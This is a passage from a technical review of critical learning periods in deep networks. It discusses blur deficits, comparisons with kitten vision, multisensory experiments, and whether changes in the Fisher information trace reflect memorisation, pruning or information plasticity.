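ResNets are relevant here because their shortcut connections help gradients reach the early layers. In deep networks without these connections, gradients can shrink on the way back from the output until the early layers hardly learn. A direct measurement also gave no sign of this problem in networks trained on blurred images, where the first layers' gradients late in training were, if anything, larger than normal.

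In their test with a constant learning rate, Achille and colleagues fixed the rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value. The normal schedule reaches that rate only around epoch 128. The test therefore shows that damage can occur without the rate falling, but not whether the rate has to be low. Pawlak later found that returning the rate to its starting value after the deficit removed most of the damage.

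More weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp, up to the point where the network stopped training properly. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows learning and limits how far the higher layers can change to make up for poor input, which pushes the lower layers to learn new features. Depth also had a strong effect, with added convolutional layers increasing the loss of accuracy at a constant learning rate. This fits the idea that later layers come to depend on the early ones and make them harder to change, although a deeper network also differs in other ways, including its number of weights.

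### Filters that stay smooth

The first-layer filters show the lasting effect of blur more directly. A filter is a small grid of weights that a unit applies to each patch of the image, and it can be displayed as a picture. In the filters shown by Achille and colleagues, a network trained on clean images has many with abrupt changes from one pixel to the next, which respond to fine detail. A network trained only on blurred images has smooth filters. When the blur ends after the critical period, the filters stay smooth despite the subsequent training on clean images.

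The pictures fit the explanation well, but they do not prove that smooth filters cause the loss of accuracy. One could test that by transplanting the first layer of a normal network into a damaged one. The filters also complicate the paper's account of where the damage is, because its layer-by-layer Fisher measurements suggest that blur strengthens the higher layers at the expense of the middle ones and leaves the lowest almost untouched. Both findings can be right, since a layer's share of the Fisher information does not measure which patterns its filters detect.

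In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children who lose their first language after an international adoption. A model switched from German to French soon lost its German, but traces of the first language remained in the lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers. Models with such traces relearned their lost language 14% faster than models never trained on it learned it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had not been trained on the lost language.

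Yet the early training on German did not harm the model's French. The model predicted the next piece of a word with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates. Early training can therefore leave a lasting trace in the lowest layers without causing lasting damage. German speech presumably contains most of the fine acoustic structure that French requires, so switching languages is more like turning a picture the right way up than removing a blur.

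### Which corruptions do damage

Pawlak repeated the main experiment with ResNet-18. His accuracies were about one percentage point below the original ones, but the damage followed the same pattern. He then tried a standard set of image corruptions, which come in five grades of severity. At grade 5, with the usual falling learning rate, they divided into three groups by how much accuracy the network lost:

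| Lasting loss of accuracy | Corruptions at severity 5 |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, saturation, spatter |
| Less than 2 percentage points | Gaussian blur, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, fog, frost, snow, impulse noise |
| More than 2 percentage points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, glass blur, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, speckle noise |

Pawlak calls grade 5 moderate, although it is the top of the standard scale. He had to extrapolate the pixelation to grade 9 to match the original blur. The main experiment of 2017 therefore used a very severe deficit, and many flaws that an ordinary dataset might contain, such as overly bright photographs, would do no lasting harm. With a constant learning rate, the mildest corruptions led to slightly better results than training on clean images throughout, perhaps because they added variety.

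Pawlak compared pixelation, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, and found that all three did more damage as they became more severe, but their ranking changed. After 140 epochs at grade 5, Gaussian noise was the most harmful of the three, but at grade 9 it was the least harmful. His explanation is that noise mainly disturbs fine detail, while heavy blur and pixelation also remove structure of intermediate size. He expects the damage to shrink towards the level that Achille and colleagues found for pure noise once a corruption hides the image completely.

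That explains the results at grade 9 better than those at grade 5, where Gaussian blur and pixelation fall into different groups even though both remove fine detail. This is partly due to the scale, since grade 5 blur and grade 5 noise do not remove equal amounts of information. The table therefore ranks particular settings of the corruptions more reliably than it ranks the types.

Pawlak also corrupted the images of only some classes. Overall accuracy stayed high, but the networks kept confusing the affected classes with others, even after training on clean images. When he corrupted half of the classes, the network often mistook members of one half for members of the other, but it did not confuse the always-clean classes with each other. In this design, a corrupted image must belong to one of the affected classes, so the network may have learned to use the corruption as a misleading clue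 to the label, as well as learning poor features.

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) argues that early blur can also benefit networks by making them more robust, much as newborns' poor eyesight may help them learn broad shapes. Raj and Gandhi blurred CIFAR-10 images heavily for 13 epochs and lightly for 27, and used mostly clean images for the other 160. For ResNet-18, the error on clean test images rose from 5.24% to 6.92%, while the average error on corrupted images fell from 25.03% to 18.78%.

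This does not contradict the original result, since accuracy on clean images still fell, but it does show that the conclusion depends on how the network is tested. The design also differs crucially from a temporary deficit, because the program kept blurring about a fifth of the images until the end of training to stop the network forgetting what it had learned early on.

A further comparison suggests that this continuing exposure accounts for most of the benefit. When Raj and Gandhi blurred 20% of the images throughout training, with no special early phase, the error on corrupted images was 18.02%, compared with 17.58% for their schedule. This difference of 0.44 percentage points is smaller than the 1.20-point gap between the 17.58% and the 18.78% they report elsewhere for the same method.

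Raj and Gandhi also tried an abrupt switch, from 20 epochs of heavy blur to 180 clean ones. The error on clean images was 20.21%, about three times that of their gradual schedule. They attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting how to recognise blurred images should not make a network worse at recognising clean ones. The result looks more like a severe critical-period effect. This is puzzling, though, because Achille and colleagues saw severe damage only when the blur lasted at least twice as long.

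### How far the comparison with kittens goes

Achille and colleagues print their two curves next to two from kittens. One kitten curve shows how visual acuity depends on how long an eye has been closed since birth, and the other, from Olson and Freeman, shows how vulnerability changes with age. The shapes are similar in both pairs. Harm grows with the length of the deficit, and sensitivity rises and then declines.

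The scales are not comparable. The vertical axes show test accuracy for networks but acuity or cortical cell responses for kittens, and the authors rescaled some of the curves to show them together. There is also no conversion between epochs and days. *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens* (Mitchell, Aronitz and colleagues, 2019) reports that vulnerability in kittens peaks at four to five weeks of age and becomes negligible between four and eight months. A closure of 10 to 12 days is short by comparison, whereas the 40-epoch blur lasts longer than the networks take to reach peak sensitivity.

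The paper fits smooth curves to the data with the difference of two exponentials, which has four adjustable parameters. This formula can fit a great many curves that rise once and then fall. The animal data also constrain the fit only weakly, because the 14 deprived kittens behind the age curve were spread over 11 different conditions, as Mitchell and Maurer show.

The timing of the tests is a more serious mismatch. The networks had 160 clean epochs to recover before the damage was measured, whereas the cortical recordings and the acuity curve both come from kittens tested as soon as the closure ended. A fairer comparison would use the kittens' acuity after weeks of normal sight. Mitchell and Maurer report that this, too, is worse after longer closures, so the qualitative parallel holds, although the printed curves don't show it.

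Even stable damage in kittens can be reversible. Mitchell and colleagues closed one eye of young kittens for a week, and the eye still had poor acuity two months later. They then kept three of the kittens in total darkness for ten days. Within 9 to 13 days of their return to the light, the weak eye saw as well as the other one, a recovery that normal visual experience alone had not produced. A network that fails to recover under one training schedule might likewise recover under another.

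The deficits also differ. The kittens' open eye competed with the closed one, whereas All-CNN has a single stream of input. Blurring all of it is closer to a cataract in both eyes. Achille and colleagues used the one-eyed data because there were too few measurements from animals with cataracts to draw a reliable curve. Mitchell and Maurer stress that the choice matters. In humans, losing the use of one eye early does more harm to simple abilities such as acuity, while losing both does more harm to complex ones such as recognising overall form. The networks' task, classifying objects, is closer to the complex abilities.

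Achille and colleagues call the comparison qualitative and say that critical periods depend on the task and deficit. They note that the usual acuity test, telling a striped pattern from plain grey, might be trivial for a network. They also leave open whether the pruning of connections in brains causes the loss of information plasticity or results from it.

### Two sources at once

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, gave a network two competing inputs, analogous to two eyes. They cut each CIFAR-10 image into left and right halves and fed them into separate copies of the early layers of ResNet-18. The network then added the two signals and processed the sum in shared layers. The two halves are about equally informative over the whole dataset, so any lasting preference for one side must come from the deficit.

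For the first epochs the program blurred only the right half, again by reducing the resolution to that of an 8 × 8 image. Then came 180 epochs with both halves clear. To see which side each unit in the last layer before the classifier depended on, Kleinman and colleagues measured how much its activation varied when they changed one half of the image and kept the other fixed. Writing these variances as SV(*L*) for changes on the left and SV(*R*) for changes on the right, they define the relative source variance as

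$$\mathrm{RSV} = \frac{\mathrm{SV}(L)-\mathrm{SV}(R)}{\mathrm{SV}(L)+\mathrm{SV}(R)}$$

A unit with variances of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit depends equally on both halves, and 1 or −1 means it ignores one of them.

After normal training, most units scored close to 0. After a long enough blur, nearly all responded only to the side that had always been clear, even though the other side had been just as sharp for 180 epochs. Final accuracy fell as the blur lasted longer, but much less than this shift might suggest, because half a picture is often enough to recognise the object. In a variant that trained the network to cope with a missing half, the researchers could also test each side alone. After a long deficit, they could no longer read the class from the side that had been blurred.

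The pattern appeared at several starting learning rates and at a constant rate of 0.0005, although that rate is again low. The damage was greater in deeper pathways, as in the earlier work, and Kleinman and colleagues explain the role of depth using a linear model that can be solved exactly. Blurring both halves together would correspond to closing both of a kitten's eyes, and comparing the results with those from blurring only one half would test directly whether competition makes the damage worse.

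A different deficit left both halves sharp but took them from different images. The network had to name the object in one half or the other, chosen at random, so it could learn from each side but not from how the two fitted together. When matching halves returned after a long deficit, the units had split into those that responded only to the left half and those that responded only to the right. Accuracy fell less than it did with blur. Kleinman and colleagues compare this deficit to a squint, in which both eyes work but do not point at the same thing.

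The loss was much larger when the task required combining the sources. The team trained a transformer, a different kind of network, to recognise 400 human actions from two frames of a video. The network could detect motion only by comparing the frames. During the deficit, the frames came from unrelated videos and the label matched one of them, chosen at random. Twenty epochs of this deficit, out of 120 epochs of training, lowered final accuracy by up to 20%, depending on when they occurred.

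Kleinman and colleagues reasoned that if competition causes the damage, a task that rewards cooperation should prevent it. They trained the same kind of transformer to fill in missing parts of both frames, with three quarters of each frame hidden, so that one could help reconstruct the other. The network then spent a further 20 epochs learning to name the actions. Showing it unrelated frames for 200 of the original 800 epochs had little effect on its final accuracy, whenever in training this happened.

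The result supports their idea, but the new task also came with a base learning rate a hundred times lower and far longer training. Reconstruction also uses no labels, so mismatched frames could not produce wrong training targets, as they could in the supervised version. The more robust network's units were divided between the two frames, rather than drawing equally on both, even without a deficit, and they remained largely divided after the final 20 epochs. Divided units are therefore weak evidence that a network has failed to combine its sources, since later layers may still combine them.

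Kleinman and colleagues suspect that training separate networks on text and images and joining them afterwards could leave the combined system unable to use information that is available only from the two together. They recommend training on both from the start. Their experiments used only sources of the same kind, either two halves of a photograph or two frames of a video, and they left unequal sources to future work.

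## Whether the rise and fall of Fisher information shows memorisation and pruning

Achille and colleagues attribute critical periods to a change inside the network, which they tracked using the trace of the Fisher information matrix, mostly in ResNets. With clean images, the trace rises steeply in the first epochs. It starts to fall once test accuracy begins to level off, and keeps falling while accuracy still rises slowly. This surprised them because they expected a network that keeps learning from its data to hold more and more information about it. They interpreted the rise as memorisation and the fall as pruning.

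Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021) also found an early peak. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, they trained ResNets on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the trace of the Fisher information peaked within roughly two to seven epochs. The height of the peak depended strongly on the learning rate. In a network trained on small ImageNet pictures, a rate about 30 times below the best one produced a much sharper rise. The early peak is therefore fairly well established, at least in image classifiers, but its meaning is much less clear.

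### The match with sensitivity to blur

To show how closely the trace follows sensitivity to a temporary blur, Achille and colleagues fitted one curve to the other:

$$F(t) = a\,e^{c\,S_k(t)} + b$$

Here *F*(*t*) is the trace at epoch *t* in a network that never had a deficit, and *S*ₖ(*t*) is the sensitivity to a deficit that starts at epoch *t* and lasts *k* epochs, where *k* is 40 or 60. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* are free parameters, fitted to bring the curves as close together as possible.

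Two of these parameters stretch the sensitivity curve vertically and shift it up or down, and *c* makes its peak more or less pointed. None of them can move the curve sideways, so the agreement about when the peak occurs is real evidence and not a product of the fitting. But this agreement depends on plotting each deficit at its first epoch. If the plot used the midpoint of the 40-epoch blur, the peak would move from epoch 30 to epoch 50. Apart from timing, the fit is weak evidence, because two smooth curves that each rise once and fall once will usually look alike when their heights and shapes can be adjusted.

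In a network that starts on blurred images, the trace also grows and stays well above normal even after the images become clear. Achille and colleagues suggest that the data are too corrupted to classify, so the network has to memorise the labels case by case. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that blur does more harm than noise because blurred images still contain some usable information. A simpler possible explanation is that networks damaged by blur, which make more errors, may also be less certain about their training images. Their output probabilities would then respond more to a small change in the weights. Comparing damaged and undamaged networks at the same training loss would help to separate the two explanations.

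### A curve from confidence alone

A toy example, not taken from any published paper, illustrates how little has to happen inside a network for the trace of the Fisher information to rise and fall.

Take a network with two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, and a single training example with label 1. The network's score, or logit, is *z* = *ab*, and it gives the correct label the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the weights start out equal and positive, gradient descent keeps them equal. The score then grows for as long as training continues, because the loss never quite reaches zero. The trace is

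$$\mathrm{tr}\,F = p(1-p)\,(a^2+b^2) = 2z\,p(1-p)$$

The last column of the table gives the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after deleting one of its two weights.

| Score *z* | Each weight | Probability of the correct label | Fisher trace | Effect of deleting one weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 1.54 | 1.24 | 0.823 | 0.448 | 0.23 |
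| 8 | 2.83 | 0.9997 | 0.005 | 0.69 |

The trace rises about 90-fold and then falls back to where it started. It rises because the weights grow, and a change in one weight affects the score more when the other is large. It falls because the network becomes confident, and near certainty even a sizeable change in the score hardly alters the probability. The network is correct on its one example from the beginning, both weights keep growing, and neither connection ever becomes redundant.

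The first and last rows have the same trace, but deleting a weight makes almost no difference in the first row and reduces the network to chance performance in the last. Achille and colleagues write that weights with low Fisher information can be pruned with little effect on performance. This is true only if the quadratic approximation still holds when a weight is set to zero. In the last row, the approximation predicts that deleting a weight has an effect of about 0.011 nats, but the actual effect is roughly 64 times larger.

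Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, describe the same effect in real networks. They tracked sharpness, in the strict sense of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. A different matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix, closely approximates the Hessian in their experiments. For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss it is also identical to the Fisher matrix:

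$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^{\top}\big)J_i$$

The Jacobian matrix *J*ᵢ holds the derivatives of the network's scores for example *i* with respect to its weights, and *p*ᵢ is the vector of output probabilities. The bracket in the middle corresponds to *p*(1 − *p*) in the toy network and shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes certain.

Cohen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and plotted the largest eigenvalue with and without the middle bracket. The eigenvalue rose and then dropped at the end of training when the bracket was included, but rose throughout when it was left out. They saw the same in a two-class version with only aeroplanes and cars. Once a network labels most examples correctly, it can lower the loss further just by scaling up its last layer, which makes its predictions more confident. Scaling up the last layer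 has no such benefit under squared-error loss, which also has no bracket of this kind. When they trained a network with squared error, sharpness rose until they stopped at 99% training accuracy, apart from a brief dip at the start.

These runs used the full training set at every step, but the drop also occurs with small batches. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) reports that when fully connected networks train on CIFAR-10 with SGD and cross-entropy loss, sharpness increases near convergence and then drops abruptly.

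Neither study measured the trace of a ResNet on the schedule that Achille and colleagues used, so neither proves that confidence caused the fall in their curve. The timing also leaves some doubt, because the drop that Cohen and colleagues saw came at the very end, in networks that had fitted nearly all their data, whereas the fall in the original curve begins when test accuracy levels off. A ResNet has probably fitted most of its CIFAR-10 training images by then, but the plots show only test accuracy. Plotting the trace with the bracket removed would test the explanation directly. Confidence would explain the fall if it disappeared from the new plot. If the fall remained, the scores themselves would have become less sensitive to the weights, which is much closer to what "pruning" suggests.

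### A curve from the size of the weights

Batch normalisation creates a second problem, because multiplying all the weights *w* that feed a normalised layer by a positive number *c* leaves the network's output *f* essentially unchanged. Differentiating *f*(*cw*) = *f*(*w*) with respect to *w* gives

$$c\,\nabla f(cw) = \nabla f(w)$$

The gradient at the larger weights is therefore smaller by a factor of *c*. The trace adds up squared gradients, so that layer's contribution falls by a factor of *c*². If the weights double, the contribution drops to a quarter.

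Ordinary training does change the size of such weights. The loss stays the same when they are rescaled, so its gradient *g* is at right angles to *w*, and by Pythagoras's theorem a plain gradient step always lengthens them:

$$\|w-\eta g\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2$$

Without weight decay, the weights can only grow, which lowers the trace. Weight decay may shrink them, which raises it. Achille and colleagues trained their ResNets with weight decay, but none of their plots shows the size of the weights, so we can't tell whether this effect raised or lowered the trace. Multiplying each layer's trace by the squared length of its weights would remove the effect, because the two factors of *c*² cancel.

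Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made a similar correction in a language model. They measured Fisher traces at all 154 published training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, on a task in which it had to predict the right closing bracket. For seven of the model's components, they calculated the trace twice, once with changes in the weights expressed relative to their typical size at the end of training and once relative to their size at each checkpoint. The two curves had a median rank correlation of 0.60, so the growth of the weights accounts for part of the curve's shape but not all of it. Pythia normalises its signals differently from a ResNet, so the exact factor of *c*² does not carry over.

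### Whether the rise is memorisation

In the networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained, Fisher information peaks too early for the network to have memorised much of its training data. They defined the end of the early phase by a training loss that roughly matched the point where the trace of the Fisher information was highest. For CIFAR-10 this loss was 1.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 30% for the correct label, compared with 10% for guessing. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 3.5, which corresponds to 3%, compared with 1% for guessing.

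The same figures also limit how much the networks' confidence can explain. Predictions this uncertain have barely reduced the middle bracket in the formula for *F*, so the sensitivity of the scores in these networks must have stopped growing, or nearly stopped. The learning rate is the most likely reason, because it strongly affected the height of the peak.

Even a high trace late in training would not show that a network had memorised individual examples. Suppose 100 training images each make the output sensitive in exactly one direction in weight space, with strength 1. If they all share the same direction, which looks like a general pattern, the Fisher matrix has one eigenvalue of 1, so its trace is 1. If their directions are all at right angles to each other, which looks like memorisation, the matrix has 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 and the trace is still 1.

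*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) found that Fisher eigenvalues can separate the memorisation of noise from the classification of real images. The researchers added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a ResNet-20 until it labelled everything correctly. The network could learn the noise images only by memorising them. The researchers then kept only the part of the first layer's weights along the directions with the largest Fisher eigenvalues. With about 45 directions, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, but the network labelled fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. Much of what the first layer contributed to memorising them therefore lay in directions with small eigenvalues.

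This was not true of the last layer, where accuracy on real and noise images rose together as the researchers kept more directions. In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the real training images wrong labels. The separation across all layers appeared when they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images only, but no longer held when they included the wrongly labelled ones. The researchers examined networks after training, so their results do not show what makes up the Fisher matrix during the early rise in Fisher information.

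Some evidence links a large trace to memorisation. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 after replacing a quarter or half of the labels with random ones, and added a penalty for a large trace. The penalty slowed learning on the randomly labelled images more than on the others. Early in training, the randomly labelled images also produced larger gradients. These results suggest that holding the trace down makes memorisation harder. They do not show that memorisation causes the trace to rise in ordinary training, especially when nearly all the labels are correct.

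### Whether the fall is pruning

If connections were becoming redundant, fewer directions in weight space should matter to the output. The trace cannot show this directly, because it also falls when the same directions all matter less. Ji and colleagues measured the trace and separately estimated how many directions had a curvature above a small threshold. They also deleted the output of each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and recorded how much the predictions changed.

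Their results partially support the idea that Fisher information measures effective connectivity. Changes in a component's trace between checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of deleting it, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But a component's trace followed the typical deletion effect across the whole model almost as well as its own, so most of this correlation reflected a trend shared across components. The relation was also much weaker for levels than for changes. The raw correlation between the two curves was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after the same adjustments. Achille and colleagues compared levels without such adjustments.

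A different Fisher quantity predicted the effect of deleting a component far better than the trace did. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's whole output slightly up or down and measured how much the predictions changed. This sensitivity had a correlation of 0.98 with the effect of deletion, and once they accounted for it, the trace added practically nothing. Among 26 components that earlier tests had identified as doing the bracket task, the number of directions that mattered was almost unrelated to the effect of deletion. As these components became more important, the model relied more heavily on directions that already mattered. A falling trace could likewise mean that the model relies less on the same directions, without losing any connections.

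The Fisher information trace for a component's weights can also change while those weights stay fixed, because it depends on the component's inputs and on how later layers use its output. Ji and colleagues attributed 21% of the changes in a component's trace to its own weights, 35% to earlier weights and 44% to later ones. So even a large fall in one layer's trace is weak evidence that the connections in that layer changed.

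Actually deleting weights does seem to lower the trace. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a lower and steadier trace in agents whose networks had been pruned, and suggests that these agents may have settled in flatter regions of the loss surface. Part of the reduction may be automatic, because a deleted weight no longer adds anything to the sum. A lower trace does not show that pruning has occurred, however, since confidence or larger weights can also lower it.

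### What speaks for the original reading

Achille and colleagues found that the log-determinant followed the same trend as the trace, although they do not plot it, so the curve does not result from ignoring the off-diagonal entries. This barely weakens the two alternative explanations, because both would also lower the log-determinant. If a network has *k* directions that matter and its normalised weights grow by a factor of *c*, the log-determinant falls by about 2*k* log *c*. With a million such directions, weights that are 1% larger lower it by about 20,000 nats. Growing confidence also lowers it by shrinking many eigenvalues at once.

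The one published plot of the log-determinant over training shows a rise but no lasting fall. In their later paper on information in the weights, Achille, Paolini and Soatto trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points in a plane and computed the Fisher matrix directly. The log-determinant grew as the boundary between the classes became more complex, with small bumps that they link to the learning of new features. They mention a similar result for CIFAR-10, but the plots they refer to compare networks only at the end of training.

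A tiny network on a two-dimensional problem may never reach a stage of consolidation, so the plot does not refute the earlier curve. It does make the interpretation look rather flexible. In this paper, Fisher information keeps growing, and the authors take that as support for interpreting it as information. In the earlier paper, it falls while the network improves, and they interpret the fall as useful forgetting.

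The ordinary gradients provide better evidence. They show no clear trend, with or without a deficit, so they do not follow sensitivity to blur. This means that not every statistic of training would have matched the sensitivity curve. The result also counts against the simplest version of the confidence explanation. In the toy network, the squared gradient for the correct label falls from a peak of about 0.15 to 0.000002 when *z* reaches 8, far more steeply than the trace. If every training image had become this easy, the gradients in the real networks should have collapsed too. The confidence explanation could still fit the result if the network confidently gets a few images wrong, since each adds almost nothing to the trace but still has a large gradient.

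A third argument concerns each layer's share of the trace, which is the evidence for information plasticity itself. Both problems affect these shares less. The shares stay the same if rising confidence shrinks every layer's contribution by the same factor, or if the weights of all layers grow at the same rate. But the weights of different layers can grow at different rates. If two layers contribute equally and the weights of one double, that layer's share falls from 50% to 20% with no change in what the network does.

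### Crossing into a wide valley

Achille and colleagues offer a second interpretation, which needs neither memorisation nor pruning. Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss, so its rise and fall could reflect the network's path across the loss surface. The network first enters a region of high curvature, which they picture as a narrow bottleneck, and learns useful features as it passes through. It then reaches a wide, flat valley and stays there. On this view, the critical period is the time the network takes to cross the bottleneck. If the data change afterwards, the network is trapped in a valley that suited the old data.

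They preferred this picture to that of a single bad valley, but a plot of curvature over time cannot show that there is a bottleneck. It measures the steepness around the points that the network visited, not the barriers between those points and better ones. The toy network produces the same plot on a smooth downhill path. Finding a barrier would require measuring the loss along routes that connect a damaged network with a healthy one.

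Low curvature does not stop a network from changing either, because it is the curvature of the loss on the old data. If the label in the toy example switches from 1 to 0 when *z* is 8, the trace stays at the same tiny value, since it does not depend on the true label. But the slope of the new loss with respect to each weight is about 2.8, ten times steeper than at any earlier point in training.

The height of the supposed bottleneck also depends on the learning rate. With full-batch gradient descent, steps become unstable once sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness keeps climbing until it reaches about this limit and then hovers there. In one run, they trained with a learning rate that set the limit at 200, and after 6,000 steps they reduced the rate, which raised the limit to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again. They conclude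 that gradient descent persistently tends towards higher curvature and that the learning rate restrains it. This is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck of fixed height that every network has to cross. With small batches, sharpness does not settle at a definite value, but it still depends heavily on the learning rate and the batch size.

This finding also helps Achille and colleagues, because it makes their learning-rate schedule an unlikely cause of the trace's decline. Their falling learning rate should have left room for curvature to increase, yet the trace fell. Cohen and colleagues also saw sharpness rise more on larger training sets and less on easy tasks, which fits the view of Achille and colleagues that Fisher information measures what the network has learned.

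### Curvature in language models

Measurements on language models show different patterns. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters with the LLaMA-2 design. Sharpness started extremely low, shot up after the first update, and then dropped steeply early in training. The rise took a single step, which is too short for a phase of memorisation. Later, gradient noise largely determined the curvature. Runs with small batches, whose gradients are noisier, ended up in wider regions of the loss landscape than runs with large batches.

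Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found that curvature kept increasing during the training of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Computing Hessian eigenvalues at this scale takes a lot of compute, so they measured critical sharpness instead, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. In smaller transformers that they trained themselves, sharpness depended on the learning-rate schedule. It fell as the rate increased during the initial warm-up, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate fell.

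The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Zhou and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian and describe a steep fall early in training. Kalra and colleagues followed training over trillions of words and word pieces, using a measure that depends on the direction of the optimiser's next step.

In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace of every component fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late. Ji and colleagues attribute the late rise to changes in the signals that reach each component, with changes in the component's own weights slightly lowering the trace. None of these models showed the ResNets' pattern of a long rise followed by a lasting fall. However, only the Pythia study measured the Fisher trace itself, and it used strings of brackets rather than ordinary text.

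## Information plasticity: what it means and whether its loss is permanent

The evidence for information plasticity comes from the Fisher information in each layer of a network. Achille and colleagues measured it in All-CNN throughout training and normalised the results, so their plots show how the layers compare but not the size of the total.

In a network trained only on clean images, the middle layers (3 to 5) held the most information. Achille and colleagues suggest that these layers process CIFAR-10 images at their most informative scale, between fine texture and overall shape. A network trained on blurred images until epoch 100 relied on layers 6 and 7 instead. Blur destroys small and medium-sized patterns but leaves the overall shape, which the higher layers process.

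If the blur ended early, layer 6 quickly lost information and the middle layers gained some. This adjustment was only partial, but the lasting harm was smaller. If the blur ended at epoch 100, the strength of each layer stayed roughly constant afterwards, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped.

Achille and colleagues use "information plasticity" in two senses. Sometimes it means the redistribution of information, which a plot can show. Elsewhere it means a network's ability to redistribute information, which is greatest in the memorisation phase, lower in the reorganisation phase, and can be lost. A plot that shows no redistribution is weaker evidence about this ability, because the network may not have needed to redistribute anything.

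### What a measure would need

The paper gives no single number for information plasticity. One could build an index from the layers' shares of the Fisher information. Let *s* be the shares when the deficit ends, *s*′ the shares after clean training, and *c* the shares in a control network that never had a deficit. If *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, then

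$$R = 1 - \frac{d(s',c)}{d(s,c)}$$

is the part of the distortion that the network has undone. Suppose the lower, middle and top layers hold 20%, 60% and 20% in the control, and 20%, 30% and 50% when the blur ends. The distortion is 30%. If the shares later reach 20%, 50% and 30%, the distortion is down to 10% and *R* is 0.67. (These figures are invented.)

Such an index would have to be computed on the same images throughout, because Fisher information depends on the images used, and switching from blurred to clean ones can change the shares even if the weights stay the same. The index should also correct for changes in the size of the weights, and it needs several control networks because shares may differ between random starting points.

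A definition of plasticity also has to include the training procedure. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) defines a plasticity gap as the difference between a network's loss on a task and the lowest loss its architecture could achieve. It treats plasticity as relative to how the weights are updated, so changing the learning rate alone can determine whether a network is plastic.

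Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, proposes a single number to measure plasticity in general, based on how many different labellings a network could move towards in one small gradient step. The exact quantity is intractable, so Cheng computes a lower bound using the trace of the Fisher information on generated pictures of overlapping rectangles and circles. A high trace indicates that a network can still change, which agrees with the claim that information plasticity is greatest while Fisher information is high.

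The measure predicts rather little, however. Cheng trained a network on a long sequence of two-class image tasks, and the measure fell steadily. After he removed the overall trend, its correlation with accuracy on the next ten tasks was 0.089, so it accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation. The four rival measures he tested, including the size of the weights and the proportion of inactive units, did worse. In a network that forecast readings from electricity transformers, the measure kept rising for up to 12 epochs, although validation loss had levelled off after three to six. The measure therefore does not always peak early and then decline. It also sums over all layers, so it cannot detect redistribution among them.

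### Upside-down images and noise

Training on upside-down images did not change the layers' shares. Achille and colleagues expected this because the training caused no lasting harm. In the index above, *d*(*s*, *c*) would be close to zero, so *R* would be meaningless. The network had nothing to redistribute, so its quick recovery does not show that it had kept its information plasticity.

White noise is harder to fit to the definition. Unlike blur, it shifted information towards the lower layers, and Achille and colleagues suggest that this made it easier for the network to reconfigure itself afterwards. But if a network loses the ability to move information after a certain point, the direction of the move should not matter. The definition probably has to be narrower, because moving information from the top layers to the middle may be harder than moving it from the bottom to the middle. One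 possible reason is that strong lower layers still pass fine detail upwards, while after blur the detail never reaches the layers that need it.

The comparison covers only three kinds of deficit, which also differ in what the network learns from them. Testing whether the layers' shares cause the damage would require deficits that distort the shares by the same amount but in different directions.

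### How it differs from related ideas

Synaptic plasticity is the ability of synapses to strengthen, weaken, form or disappear. Biologists attribute critical periods in animals to biochemical processes that open and close windows of plasticity. All-CNN has no such process. It updates its weights by the same rule at epoch 100 as at epoch 1, apart from the learning rate, which is therefore the closest equivalent in the experiment to a biochemical limit on plasticity.

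Catastrophic forgetting is poor performance on old data after training on something else, whereas a network damaged by early blur does badly on the new data. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. Cheng found that networks with higher local redundancy tended to forget more of the previous task, with a correlation of 0.13.

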